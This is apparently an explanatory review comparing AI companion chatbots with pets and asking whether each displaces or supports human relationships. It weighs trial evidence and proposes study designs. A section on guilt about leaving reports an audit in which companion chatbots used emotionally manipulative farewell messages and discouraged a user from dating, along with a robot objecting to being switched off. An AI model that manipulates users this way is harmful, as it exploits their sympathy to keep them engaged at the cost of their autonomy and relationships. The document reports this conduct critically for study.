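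The experiment's results for assistants could overstate or understate the effect of companions. People use companions for social conversation, so telling Replika about an argument at work may replace a call to a friend more directly than asking ChatGPT for a recipe replaces a call to a parent. But many people use companions late at night or when nobody is around, when there may be no conversation to replace. Practical questions come up during the day, when colleagues and family are within reach, so a task assistant could displace more contact with people than a companion does.

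### Substitution or complement

Some studies have directly tested whether chatbots replace or complement human contact, with mixed results. *A Substitution or Complementary Effect* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two settings. Where chatbots and people provided the same service, people who trusted the chatbots thought they offered more and were less inclined to deal with the human staff. Where the chatbot was a social partner, people who trusted it were more willing to talk to strangers. The researchers conclude that chatbots replace people in tasks but complement them socially.

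The first half fits what Zhao and colleagues found. The second half is weaker evidence about companions than it seems. People may be readier to talk to strangers after getting used to a chatbot, but the usual worry is that companion users will neglect the friends they already have. Xia and colleagues also measured intentions, and someone who intends to meet new people may still stay home.

A study in *Psychology & Marketing* by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria reached a more negative conclusion about social chatbots. Petrova (2026) reports in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* that the researchers began with online comments about Replika, including one from a user who was "hardly left with any time" for friends. They then asked 167 university students to read about talking to a chatbot that was either emotionally intelligent or robotic. Those who read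 about the emotionally intelligent one rated their own psychological wellbeing higher but their social wellbeing, which covers face-to-face relationships, lower. Feeling close to the chatbot accounted for both differences.

In a second experiment, with 350 students, some watched a video and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in their room through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world. This strengthened both effects. However, the students were reacting to scenarios, so their answers can't show whether using a companion changes friendships over time. The answers show what young people expect a companion to do to their social lives, and those expectations may come partly from the same public debate that researchers are trying to settle.

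Heavy users, by contrast, often describe chatbots as a complement to their human relationships. Manoli and colleagues report this in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), where users saw benefits that people could not provide, such as constant availability and endless patience. These users know far more about AI companions than students reading a scenario. But someone who has gradually stopped phoning their sister may not connect the change with their use of an app.

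De Freitas cites a six-week study in which people who used a chatbot became less lonely than a group who did nothing, and felt more connected to their university. This is evidence that a companion can add to someone's sense of belonging. It does not show that the chatbot increased contact, because a student can feel closer to a university without seeing more of the people in it.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano compared a chatbot with word games and also asked the 183 participants about their human relationships. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. That is more than twice as large as any difference that giving up AI produced in Zhao and colleagues'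 experiment, so the trial rules out large effects on relationships but not effects as small as those.

The French trial by Fréget and colleagues was large enough to detect small effects and, as described earlier, found evidence of substitution. Its daily personal conversations were closer to companionship than most of what Zhao and colleagues' participants did with ChatGPT. But the people in the French trial talked to AI because researchers asked them to, and many of them presumably had someone to eat dinner with. People who seek out an AI companion on their own may share fewer dinners to begin with, which would leave less time with others for the AI to displace.

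## How a companion changes dealings with other people

A companion can also change someone's relationships without reducing the time they spend with people. A shy teenager might use a chatbot to rehearse a phone call and then find the call easier to make. A man who gets used to an AI partner that never disagrees with him might start to find his wife tiring. Both are examples of spillover, in which dealing with a companion changes how someone deals with people. A pet can also change how other people behave towards its owner.

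### Why strangers talk to people with dogs

*Dogs as catalysts for social interactions* (2000), by June McNicholas and Glyn Collis of the University of Warwick, reports two experiments. In the first, a researcher went about her ordinary day, sometimes with a dog and sometimes without. Earlier studies were confined to places where people usually walk dogs, but she also took the dog on other daily business. The dog had learned to ignore passers-by, so any extra conversations did not start with it approaching someone. According to Day (2000), in *Puppy love*, McNicholas recorded 156 interactions with strangers over five days with the dog and 50 over five days without it.

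In the second experiment a man did the same, sometimes in smart clothes and sometimes in scruffy ones. More people spoke to him when he looked smart, but the dog made a bigger difference than the clothes. Day reports a tenfold increase with the dog, whichever outfit he wore.

Only two people took part as walkers, and both knew when they had the dog with them, so they may have looked more relaxed or approachable on those days. The review *Unleashing their potential* points out that in the controlled experiments the other person started the conversation, which makes it less likely that the walkers produced the effect themselves.

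Wells (2004), in *The facilitation of social interactions by domestic dogs*, recorded how 1,800 pedestrians responded to a woman who was alone or accompanied by a Labrador puppy, an adult Labrador, a Rottweiler, a teddy bear or a potted plant. According to the review *Dogs in the Workplace*, more than 30% of strangers spoke to her when she had a Labrador of either age, and fewer than 5% did so when she was alone or had the Rottweiler, the bear or the plant. This contradicts the University of Warwick's *New Research Shows Owning a Dog Helps People Make Friends* (2000), which states that a dog's effect on social contact is the same whatever the dog looks like.

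Dogs also seem to make strangers more helpful. *Psychosocial and Psychophysiological Effects of Human-Animal Interactions* describes experiments by Guéguen and Ciccotti in which people were more willing to help a man, and young women were more willing to give him their phone number, when he had a dog with him.

### From a chat to a friendship

In *The Pet Factor*, Wood, Martin and colleagues (2015) looked at whether conversations on the pavement become relationships. In 2012, interviewers telephoned 2,692 adults who had lived in their neighbourhood for at least a year, in Perth, Australia, and in San Diego, Portland and Nashville in the United States. Among pet owners, 86% had got to know someone new in their neighbourhood, compared with 77% of people without pets. After adjustment for age, sex, education, ethnicity and children at home, pet owners' odds of having done so were 1.6 times those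 of non-owners.

The interviewers then asked owners what they had gained through their pet. The table combines the four cities.

| Through their pet, owners had | Share of 1,579 owners |
|---|---|
| Got to know someone in the neighbourhood | 51% |
| Met at least one person they now regarded as a friend | 27% |
| Met someone they could turn to for at least one kind of support | 42% |
| Met someone they could talk to about a worry | 18% |

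Dog owners had five times the odds of other pet owners of having got to know someone through their pet. Among dog owners, those who walked the dog had three times the odds of those who did not. Other pets sometimes helped their owners meet people too. For example, a woman in Perth got to know her neighbours by returning the socks that her cat had stolen from their houses.

These figures probably overstate what pets contribute. Before mentioning pets, the interviewers asked everyone who had got to know people locally how it had happened. Of these, 13% named pets and 77% said it came from being neighbours. Even if every mention of pets came from an owner, at most 22% of the owners who had got to know someone named them, far fewer than the half who agreed when a question suggested pets had helped. Many owners may have first talked to a neighbour about the dog but would have met that neighbour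 anyway.

Wood and colleagues also state that they measured support people had actually received, but their question was whether owners had met anyone they *could* ask for advice, information or a favour. Many people would answer yes without ever having asked. One author worked at the WALTHAM Centre for Pet Nutrition, owned by Mars. The researchers caution that sociable people may be more likely to own pets.

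Comparing dog owners with cat owners avoids part of this problem, because both have chosen to keep an animal. Potter, Saddiki and Balzer (2019), in *Dog Walking Mediates the Relationship Between Dog Ownership and Neighborhood Social Interaction*, surveyed 99 pet owners aged 55 or over. Dog owners were 2.4 times as likely as cat owners to meet their neighbours. Despite the title, the evidence that walking explains this difference is weak. Each additional five walks a week was associated with 1.7 times the odds of meeting a neighbour, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 3.1, so there may be no relationship.

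Relationships that begin with a dog often stay tied to the dog. Ishiguro, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Dog ownership enhances anchored personal relationships and sense of community*, studied ties between people who regularly meet in one place but seldom see each other elsewhere, like the regulars at a bar. Among 377 people in and around a suburb of Tokyo, dog owners were more likely to have such ties and had more passing conversations, but after adjustment for demographics they were no more likely to have friends in the neighbourhood. Cat owners had no advantage of either kind. In an earlier Japanese survey cited in the paper, owners knew the names of about 30 other people's dogs but only 11 of the dogs' owners.

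The Tokyo survey recruited some participants through two groups of dog owners who patrol the area to prevent crime. Patrol members are bound to know other people by sight, so the link between dogs and place-bound ties may be weaker among ordinary owners. But this bias should also have made dog owners appear to have more friends, and the survey did not find that.

The effect depends on how passers-by react, so it may not reach everyone. *Love, fear, and the human-animal bond* cites research by Mayorga-Gallo in Durham, North Carolina, in which White residents gained neighbourhood ties through their pets but non-White residents did not. In interviews reported in *I Walk My Dog Because It Makes Me Happy*, some owners valued the walk as time alone and resented interruptions.

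Gillet, Turcsán and Kubinyi (2025), in *Perceived costs and benefits of companion dog keeping*, asked Hungarian owners to name the biggest benefit of having a dog. Of the 217 who gave usable answers, 61% named their relationship with the dog and only 5% mentioned relationships with other people. Yet when owners rated statements from −3 (a big disadvantage) to +3 (a big advantage), the idea that a dog makes it easier to interact with others averaged +1.99. Most owners apparently welcomed this contact but did not keep a dog for its sake. Asking chatbot users only about the main benefit of a companion could likewise miss its effects on their relationships with other people.

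### A companion that nobody else sees

People mostly use chatbots alone, so any effect a chatbot has on their dealings with others has to come from a change in the user, who may become more confident, for example, or learn what to say. Knox and colleagues add that AI systems often work badly with several people at once. They compare this with YouTube, which cannot recommend videos for people watching together and so gives them a reason to watch alone.

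Users can still meet one another online. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions, which have about 3 million members in total. As at a dog park, a shared interest gives strangers something to talk about. But people have to seek out a forum, and its members may live in different countries, so they are less likely to meet someone there who can collect their post or drive them to the doctor.

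Designers could make a companion that encourages its user to spend time with other people. Knox and colleagues suggest that it could wish users a good time when they leave to see friends and respond warmly when they mention other relationships, but this recommendation is untested. Such a companion would mostly encourage people to see friends they already have, whereas a dog can bring its owner into contact with strangers. A chatbot that a user and a friend talked to together would be a closer equivalent, provided it could tell them apart and remember both.

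### Practising on a chatbot

The most obvious way a private companion could improve someone's dealings with people is by letting them rehearse. De Freitas reports that in the 2025 Common Sense survey, 18% of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions and 12% used them for role-play. De Freitas treats this as early evidence that a companion can serve as a secure base. The survey cannot show whether these teenagers got on better with people afterwards.

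Dogs can also give people practice in talking to strangers. *Psychiatric service dogs reduce loneliness and improve social functioning* describes interviews with South African adults who have mental health conditions and a trained assistance dog. One participant would once have been too scared to talk to people, but said they learned that they could because strangers inevitably commented on the dog during walks. A conversation with a chatbot is easier to begin because nothing is at stake, but for the same reason it may teach less to someone who fears being judged.

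Early evidence on whether companions help or harm human relationships came from users' own accounts. In a 2024 study, Maples and colleagues asked students who used Replika whether it had stimulated or displaced their relationships with people, and some reported stimulation and some displacement. Such answers depend on users guessing what their social lives would have been like without the app, which later experiments did not require. As described earlier, on average, talking to AI reduced time with people in the French trial, and people who gave up ChatGPT saw more of others.

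*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, by Chandra and others, reports more encouraging results. For five weeks, 89 of the 149 participants talked to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while the rest used AI as they normally would. Those who talked to the chatbot became more attached to it, but they also said they liked spending time with other people, increasingly so as the weeks went by. The study did not follow up on whether they sought out more company.

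### The trial with Replika and word games

Guingrich and Graziano's trial, which, as noted earlier, found no overall effect, is the most careful test of spillover so far. They randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or to play the *New York Times* word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Like chatting with Replika, the games are solitary, word-based and played on a screen. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof and did their task on 6.6 days a week on average. The analysis covers the 155 who finished.

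An 18-item scale measured social health, with questions about friendships, family and support in a crisis. Participants also rated how much the daily task had harmed or helped their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. Neither measure showed an overall effect. People who chatted with Replika every day rated its effect on their relationships about the same as the others rated the effect of word games.

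Replika users did want company more than players did, averaging 1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after a week. The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by day 21. If a chatbot satisfied the desire for company, Replika users should have wanted it less than players did. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the result as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the questions asked only whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so some may have been thinking of Replika.

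The paper puts more weight on a pattern within the Replika group. The more people wanted company on the first day, the more human qualities, such as feelings and consciousness, they tended to see in Replika. Those who saw more of these qualities also reported a larger effect on their relationships. The researchers infer that wanting company leads people to treat a chatbot as human, which makes habits from those conversations carry over to people. They estimated the size of this indirect effect by multiplying the two associations, as Zhang and colleagues did for time with people.

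| Link | Replika group | Word-game group |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting company → seeing the chatbot or game as human | 0.54* | 0.08 |
| Seeing it as human → reported effect on relationships | 0.30* | 0.31* |
| Route through seeing it as human (the two links multiplied) | 0.16* | 0.02 |
| Remaining link between wanting company and reported effect | 0.13 | 0.16 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant estimate. The second row is the main reason for doubt, because people who saw human qualities in word games also said the games had affected their relationships, and the link was as strong as it was for Replika. Wordle is unlikely to affect family relationships by seeming human. A simpler explanation is that some people give high ratings to whatever a questionnaire asks about.

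The experiment randomly assigned people to use Replika, but not to see it as human. Someone who enjoys new technology, or who wanted the experiment to work, may have rated the chatbot as both more lifelike and more helpful. This analysis also relied on participants' own opinions of Replika's influence. On the 18-item scale, whose questions covered their relationships without mentioning Replika, people who saw the chatbot as more human did not have better or worse social health. The finding of no overall effect is therefore much firmer than the proposed mechanism, although it does not rule out small effects.

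Even if the mechanism were real, it would not clearly be harmful. The analysis measured the size of the reported effect but not its direction, so a rating of "moderately harmful" counted the same as "moderately helpful". A separate analysis showed that people who saw Replika as more human mostly thought it had helped their relationships, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.71. The paper nonetheless says the finding "may be cause for concern".

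Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, randomised how human a chatbot seemed and found no clear effect on loneliness or social connection.

Guingrich and Graziano's participants also differ from people who choose a companion. Four weeks after the trial, 65 people in each group answered a survey. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept using the app, while 40 (62%) of the word-game group had kept playing. Most of the Replika group evidently did not form the kind of bond that worries critics. The 31 more vulnerable users, who scored worse on measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health, did not report larger effects than the other 47. The trial tested three weeks of use by ordinary adults who had not asked for a companion, and long-term users could respond differently.

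### Whether people come to seem like hard work

As noted earlier, a partner who is always available and accommodating might make the compromises of human relationships feel less worthwhile. Knox and colleagues similarly suggest that if companions one day offer healthier relationships than people can, human relationships may come to seem burdensome. They also worry that users who can reset a companion, change its memory or leave it whenever they like might come to expect the same control over people. And someone who can insult a chatbot without consequences might get into the habit. They present these as hypotheses for others to test.

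The experimental work by Ibrahim and others on flattering chatbots, described earlier, is direct evidence that a chatbot's agreement can change how its users see other people. But the change was small and was in ratings, so those users may have treated their friends just as before.

A second experiment, cited by Guingrich and Graziano, suggests another way machines could change attitudes. Kim and McGill (2023) showed people a video of a robot that either danced, as a human might, or moved objects. Those who watched it dance were more willing to accept inhumane treatment of service workers. Seeing human qualities in a machine may have led them to see people as more machine-like. But the robot did not agree with viewers or answer them at any hour, as a companion can, so the experiment does not test the claim that companions change what people expect of others.

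Agarwal and colleagues extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 Reddit posts, sorted the companions into ten roles such as soulmate, philosopher and coach, and looked for signs of behavioural addiction. Romantic companions were mainly associated with using the chatbot to manage moods (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Signs of disruption to the user's life, which include harm to offline relationships, were more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) than with romantic ones. These results don't fit the idea that an undemanding partner makes other people seem like hard work, which would lead us to expect romantic companions to do the most damage to other relationships.

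One possible reason is that people now ask a coach or guardian the practical questions they used to ask friends or parents, much as Zhao and colleagues found with ChatGPT. But the study also counts harm to personal goals as disruption, and people who want a coach may be more likely to have goals that are going badly and to write about them. The researchers inferred the signs from what users chose to post, and from the largest community they kept only posts with substantial approval from other members. The percentages describe what people write about on Reddit and cannot show how often companions harm relationships.

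Evidence from pets also counts against the idea that a companion's acceptance alone makes people less satisfied with each other. A dog never argues or criticises, yet in the Hungarian surveys described earlier, owners who rated their dogs highly did not rate people lower. However, generally warm owners may rate both dogs and people highly, which could hide an effect.

### Guilt about leaving

Companions may also affect relationships by getting people to look after them. De Freitas contrasts attachment with caregiving, the motive that leads people to comfort someone who seems distressed. A chatbot can produce text that expresses hurt or fear as well as sympathy. A user who tries to leave such a chatbot gives up a source of comfort and also seems to be abandoning someone in need. De Freitas calls the second effect "caregiving-system capture" and argues that companies have a reason to encourage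 it, because companion apps typically make money from engagement.

The main evidence is an audit of five leading companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative messages when users tried to say goodbye. One chatbot replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?", and in another example the character grabbed the user's wrist to stop them leaving. Knox and colleagues add that some replies hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. In a sample from the general population, such messages made people stay longer.

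People may have stayed in the conversation longer for reasons other than guilt, such as wanting to argue or being curious about what the chatbot would produce next. Knox and colleagues describe an experiment that gives better evidence of motive. Horstmann and others (2018) asked people to switch off a small humanoid robot, and for some participants the robot voiced a fearful objection. Those participants left it on more often than the others did, and many gave compassion as their reason.

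No one has yet tested De Freitas's prediction that delaying goodbyes to a chatbot leads people to neglect their friends. A second prediction is that farewell messages will keep people on the app longer if an experiment has first strengthened their attachment, for instance through personalisation or repeated conversations. An extra five minutes on an app would matter little to a friendship, but feeling responsible for a chatbot every evening could matter more if it led someone to turn down invitations.

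Some companions also directly discourage other relationships. Knox and colleagues quote a user whose Replika repeatedly told him it would prefer that he not date anyone else, and they suggest that users may go out less to avoid such reactions. But guilt does not always increase use. Knox and colleagues also quote a man who realised that his Replika might cease to exist if he could no longer look after it. The thought troubled him so much that he had still not talked to it a day later.

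A dog's needs can keep its owner away from people too, and Gillet and colleagues add that owners may fall out with neighbours over the dog's behaviour. But those needs are real, and a walk or a meal satisfies them. Meeting them often takes the owner outdoors among other people, and a third of the Hungarian owners shared the work with someone else. One owner wrote that most of her communication with her adult children, who live in another city, centred on the dog. By contrast, a user who responds to an app's appeal for attention stays on the phone, alone, and the app can repeat the appeal at every goodbye.

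The virtual pets of the 1990s show that simulated needs do not have to work this way. Children were upset when a neglected Tamagotchi died, but Knox and colleagues point out that some Tamagotchis found a partner in adulthood and left instead of dying. A companion app could likewise end a conversation or a relationship without suggesting that the user had done harm.

De Freitas thinks that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable to appeals for care because they have fewer others to look after, and that adolescents may be too because they are sensitive to social signals and less able to control impulses. A widow with nobody left to care for may give a chatbot attention that no person would have received, as she might with a cat, whereas a teenager's attention to a chatbot is more likely to come at the expense of friends and family.

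## Study designs that could settle the question

To find out whether a dog changes its owner's friendships, researchers would ideally recruit a thousand people without dogs, give dogs to half of them at random, and compare how often the two groups saw their friends a year later. Almost nobody has tried anything like this. Such experiments are much easier to run with chatbots, and the few trials that assigned animals show what can go wrong.

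### Why researchers rarely randomised pets

Powell and colleagues considered random assignment unworkable because people who never wanted a dog might neglect it and would be burdened with the cost and work of looking after it. Participants in their Sydney study chose their own group, and the groups differed from the start. Among the new owners, 47% had no university degree, compared with 17% of those who agreed to wait for a dog and 12% of those who did not want one. Because of this imbalance, adjusting for education could make the apparent benefit disappear.

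Even people who like the idea of an animal may be allergic to it or afraid of it. *Methodological Considerations in Designing and Evaluating Animal-Assisted Interventions* points out that researchers have to screen for both and obtain consent before assigning anyone, so a trial can only include people who are comfortable with animals.

Researchers also cannot hide from people whether they have been given a dog, as they can with a drug and a dummy pill. *Animal-Assisted Therapy in Dementia* reviewed 17 randomised trials and rated seven at high risk of bias and the other ten as raising some concerns, partly because patients and staff knew who was getting the animal. Someone who expects a dog to cheer them up may report feeling more cheerful for that reason alone.

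The main exception is the stockbroker trial that Karen Allen ran at the University at Buffalo. *Pet Dog Or Cat Controls Blood Pressure Better Than ACE Inhibitor* (Baker, 1999) describes how Allen avoided the welfare problem by enrolling only people who agreed to get a dog or cat of their choice if randomly selected. The 48 participants, half of them women, had high blood pressure, had lived alone for more than five years and had owned no pet in that time. Half then got a pet, and everyone took the same blood pressure drug.

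Six months after randomly assigning participants to get a pet or not, the researchers had them do mental arithmetic and give a speech at home. Under stress, systolic pressure averaged 131 among those with a pet and 141 among those without, according to *Pet ownership, but not ace inhibitor therapy, blunts home blood pressure responses* (2001). The University at Buffalo's *Deconstructing the Pet-Effect on Cardiovascular Health* (2004) explains that Allen, one of the researchers, wanted to test whether people who choose pets already cope better with stress. Random assignment makes that an unlikely explanation for the difference.

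The gap between the pet and comparison groups was about 1.4 standard deviations, large enough to detect with 24 people in each group. But the pets were in the room during the tests, so the result may reflect an animal's calming presence rather than a lasting change in the owner. The published results include no measure of how often participants saw other people. After Allen told the comparison group about the findings, many of them got pets, so a longer comparison was no longer possible.

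The study of shelter adopters by McConnell and colleagues had no comparison group. In the Sydney study, loneliness also fell among people who did not get a dog, by about 3 points on the 60-point scale over eight months. Powell and colleagues suggest that taking part in a study may change how people answer, which could also explain some of the improvement among shelter adopters.

Researchers can also randomise when people get a dog. For *Sociodemographic correlates of prospective dog owners' intentions to participate in controlled trials* (2018), Chia, Powell and colleagues surveyed 3,472 visitors to an Australian pet adoption website. About 77% were interested in joining a study of dogs and health, and 53% would still be interested if they had to wait up to three months for their dog. A trial could therefore recruit people who want a dog and randomly assign who gets one now and who waits.

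*The cortisol awakening response in a 3 month clinical trial* describes a similar trial of service dogs for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. The charity that supplied the dogs had a long waiting list, so the researchers grouped veterans who were close together on it into blocks of four and randomly chose who got a dog at once and who waited. The two groups should therefore have been equally keen on having a dog. But the comparison ends when the waiting group gets dogs, and three months may be too short for a friendship to change.

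Smaller animals are easier to assign. In the Korean trial *Effects of Pet Insects on Cognitive Function among the Elderly*, 48 older people either kept four or five caged crickets for eight weeks or kept none. Even so, *Human Health Benefits of Non-Conventional Companion Animals* (Macauley and Chur-Hansen, 2022) found only two randomised trials among 19 studies of pets other than dogs, cats and horses. Crickets are easy to assign because they need little space or care, but that also makes them unlikely to change anyone's social life. Looking after them takes little time away from other people, and they are unlikely to start conversations with strangers.

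### What a chatbot allows

A chatbot costs little to provide, and no animal suffers if the recipient ignores it, so researchers can assign one to people who had not sought one and later take it away. Participants may still be hurt, since some become attached within weeks. A careful trial would let them keep the chatbot or stop using it gradually, and would monitor those who lose it for distress.

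Researchers can also change one feature of a chatbot and keep the rest the same, which breeders cannot do with dogs. Participants don't need to know which version they have, so comparing versions avoids much of the bias from expectations. Kirk and colleagues used this design in their trial of warmer and colder chatbots.

Louis Fréget, one of the researchers behind the French trial, told Fortune (2026) that some conversations with AI "may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. This could help explain why contact falls. To test it, researchers could give half the participants a chatbot that discusses a grievance for as long as they like, and the other half one that changes the subject after ten minutes and suggests calling a friend. If Fréget is right, the second group should spend more time with other people.

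Finally, chatbots record how people use them. Fang and colleagues could count every message in their four-week trial, whereas researchers usually have to ask owners how much time they spend with a pet. Time stamps would also show whether someone talks to a companion at three in the morning, when friends are probably asleep, or at seven in the evening, when they might have been at dinner with friends. However, logs from one app do not show what someone does on another, or whether they would otherwise have phoned someone.

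### Assigning a companion, with three comparison groups

The most direct design assigns some people to a companion and others to something else. Because each comparison answers a different question, a good trial would have three other groups:

- **Nothing:** people carry on as usual. The difference in contact between them and the companion group estimates H(1) − H(0), the effect of having the companion.
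- **An activity without AI:** people spend the same time each day on something like word games. Comparing them with the companion group shows whether the companion does more than any solitary pastime.
- **Human contact:** people text or meet another person each day. This shows whether a companion does as much good as a programme that introduces people to each other.

Existing trials have one or two of these comparison groups. Guingrich and Graziano used only word games. The trial of first-year students described by UBC had a human peer and a one-sentence journal, which took so little time that it was almost the same as doing nothing.

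A trial can miss displacement if it has no group that carries on as usual. Suppose people in that group spend 10 hours a week with others, people assigned to word games 9.5 hours, and people assigned to a companion 9.4. The companion has reduced its users' time with others by 0.6 hours, but a trial that compared it only with word games would find a reduction of 0.1 hours. Most of the reduction comes from having a daily task on a screen, but it still counts as displacement.

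Therapy-dog researchers have used several groups to separate the effect of the dog from that of its handler. In *A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial Examining the Impact of Therapy Dog Visitation*, psychiatric patients received visits from a handler with a dog, visits from a handler alone, or their usual care. *A pilot randomized controlled trial to examine the impact of a therapy dog intervention on loneliness* used the same kinds of group. Among patients with no dog at home, loneliness fell more with the dog, but it also fell significantly when the handler came alone. Without the handler-only group, the researchers would have credited the dog with some of the benefit of a human visitor.

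The main weakness of this design is that participants may never have wanted a companion and may treat the daily chats as a chore. The group assigned no activity is also hard to keep free of AI, since its members can open ChatGPT whenever they like. In the group assigned to human contact, researchers have to count time with the assigned partner separately from time with everyone else, or the assigned contact itself will be mistaken for an improvement in participants' social lives.

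### Offering a companion without requiring one

An encouragement design randomises the offer of a companion, or an incentive to use it, and leaves actual use to the participant. Researchers might give half of a sample a free subscription and then see who uses it. Simply comparing users with non-users would bring back selection. Instead, researchers compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, and then divide, as Gmeiner and Gschwandtner did with watchful neighbourhoods and pets:

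Effect of using a companion on contact = (effect of the offer on contact) ÷ (effect of the offer on use)

In a hypothetical example, 60% of people offered a free subscription use a companion, and 10% of people without the offer find one on their own. Those with the offer spend 9.6 hours a week with other people, and those without it spend 10. The offer makes no difference to the 40% who ignore it or the 10% who would have used a companion anyway, so the whole 0.4-hour gap comes from the other 50%. For them, using a companion reduces contact by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 hours a week.

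The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Chance alone decides who gets the offer.
- The offer changes use by a good margin, since dividing by a small number magnifies any error.
- The offer affects contact only by changing use.
- Nobody uses a companion less because of the offer, for instance out of irritation at being pushed.

The third is the easiest to break. If the offer comes with a daily message asking people to talk about their feelings, the message might prompt some to phone a friend and others to stay in and brood. If the message cuts contact by 0.1 hours with or without a chatbot, the formula would overstate the effect of the companion by 0.2 hours. Sending the other group daily messages about something unrelated would remove part of the problem.

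The French trial comes close to this design. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the trial's entry in a public registry, describes the treatment as a nudge. Participants picked their own AI tool. Fréget and colleagues report that the nudge substantially raised the use of AI for social and emotional purposes. The estimated increase in dinners eaten alone covers everyone who received the nudge, including people who ignored it. If the four assumptions hold, the effect on people who changed their habits was larger.

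But the nudge was to have at least one personal conversation a day, more than most people would choose. Offering free access with no quota would come closer to ordinary use. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app called Flourish in a six-week trial at several universities. Participants were asked to use it at least twice a week and averaged 3.5 days. The researchers compared the two groups as assigned, including people who hardly opened the app, so they estimated the effect of offering it.

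The formula gives the effect only for people whose use depends on the offer. It does not apply to someone who would have paid for Replika anyway, or to someone who would refuse a companion even if it were free. A company launching a new companion could study keener people by admitting applicants by lottery, much as the veterans' trial used its waiting list. Unlike the veterans, applicants who lost the lottery could immediately download a rival app, which would shrink the gap in use between the groups.

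### Taking the chatbot away from people who use it

Deactivation experiments pay existing users to stop using a chatbot, which shows what their social lives would be like without it. Trials that introduce a chatbot to newcomers cannot show this. Zhao and colleagues, whose participants saw more of other people after giving up AI, also point out that people who have never used AI are becoming scarce, so trials that introduce it will get harder to run.

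The two designs' results need not mirror each other, because friendships may weaken and recover slowly. Small effects in both kinds of experiment would therefore not rule out a large loss of friendships over several years.

The people who agree to stop are also unusual. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues screened, only 1,250 met the criteria, which included accepting $40 a week. Researchers could ask each user for the lowest payment they would accept to stop, and also pay some of the users who ask for much more. If contact with other people rises more among those who asked for $200 than among those who accepted $40, a study that recruits only the second group understates the effect.

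Researchers running an experiment on AI companions would also have to decide which chatbots to block. If they blocked only Replika, participants could still confide in ChatGPT, and this is the result a regulator would need when thinking of restricting one app. Blocking every chatbot would come closer to showing how AI companionship as a whole affects human relationships. Randomly assigning participants to either the Replika block or the full block would answer both questions.

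Researchers cannot blind participants to the loss of an app. Even if the control group stops for a day, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, participants who stop for two weeks have more reason to expect an effect and to justify having stopped.

### App changes and age limits

When a company or a government changes who can use a companion, researchers can study the change as a natural experiment. These experiments can include devoted users who would never volunteer to give up their companion. De Freitas describes a study of two such changes, Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both angered users, but the Replika change produced more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health.

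These studies measured what people wrote on Reddit, so they show how users felt about the change but not whether they contacted friends afterwards. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combines quasi-experiments on social media data with interviews, which can suggest why people's posts change. Neither source records how many people a user saw in a given week, and the online data omit users who never post.

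As a natural experiment, Replika's change also lacked a comparison group, because the company removed the feature everywhere. Anything else that happened that month, such as press coverage of the change, could also explain what users did next. If the company had removed the feature only in Italy, whose data protection authority had prompted the change, researchers could have compared Italian users with Spanish ones.

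One comparison is still possible because the company later restored the old version only for people who had signed up before February. People who joined on 31 January probably differed little otherwise from those who joined a day later, so comparing them would come close to random assignment. However, these new users had barely had time to form a bond.

Age limits could be more useful. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors cut off 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds. Researchers could use a survey that was already running to compare how much time teenagers just under and just over 18 spent with friends before and after the ban. Suppose 16- and 17-year-olds went from 12 hours a week to 12.5, while 18- and 19-year-olds went from 11 to 11.2. The younger group gained 0.5 hours and the older group 0.2, so the ban's estimated effect is an extra 0.3 hours a week. This assumes that both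 groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

That assumption is shaky at this age, because many 18-year-olds are leaving school, moving away or starting work. Comparing the same ages in the previous year would help remove such differences. Teenagers can also lie about their age or move to another chatbot, so the ban may have reduced use much less than its wording suggests. If researchers know how much it reduced use, they can apply the same formula as for an offer, dividing the ban's effect on contact by its effect on use.

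### What to measure

Contact with people should be the main outcome, and the best way to measure it is to ask often. A short daily survey, like those in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, relies less on memory than a question about the past four months. The survey should also cover phone and video calls, which Zhang and colleagues left out of their question about time with others, and record who the other person was. Otherwise a lost evening with a sister and a chat with a new colleague would cancel out in the total.

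Researchers should also count people's relationships and ask how close each one is. At the start, each participant could list the people who matter to them, and a year later say how close they feel to each one and when they last talked. A list made in advance stops participants from forgetting someone they have lost touch with. It would also show whether a companion makes people lose acquaintances but not their best friends.

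A trial should measure loneliness with both the full 20-item UCLA scale and a single question about the past day, because some earlier studies of dogs and chatbots found changes only on a single question. Using both in a large trial would help to show why. The researchers should name the main measure in advance, so that they can't pick the one with the more interesting result. The pre-analysis plan by Fréget and colleagues committed them to examine both felt loneliness and actual isolation.

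Each participant could name two friends or partners at the start, and researchers could ask them how often they had been in touch, how close they felt and whether the participant still confided in them. These friends and partners need not know who has an AI companion, so expectations would influence their answers less, although participants may tell them. In dementia trials that scored patients' behaviour on video, by contrast, the scorers could see the dog. Friends' reports would also show whether the friends themselves had lost company or support. However, the most isolated participants may have nobody to name.

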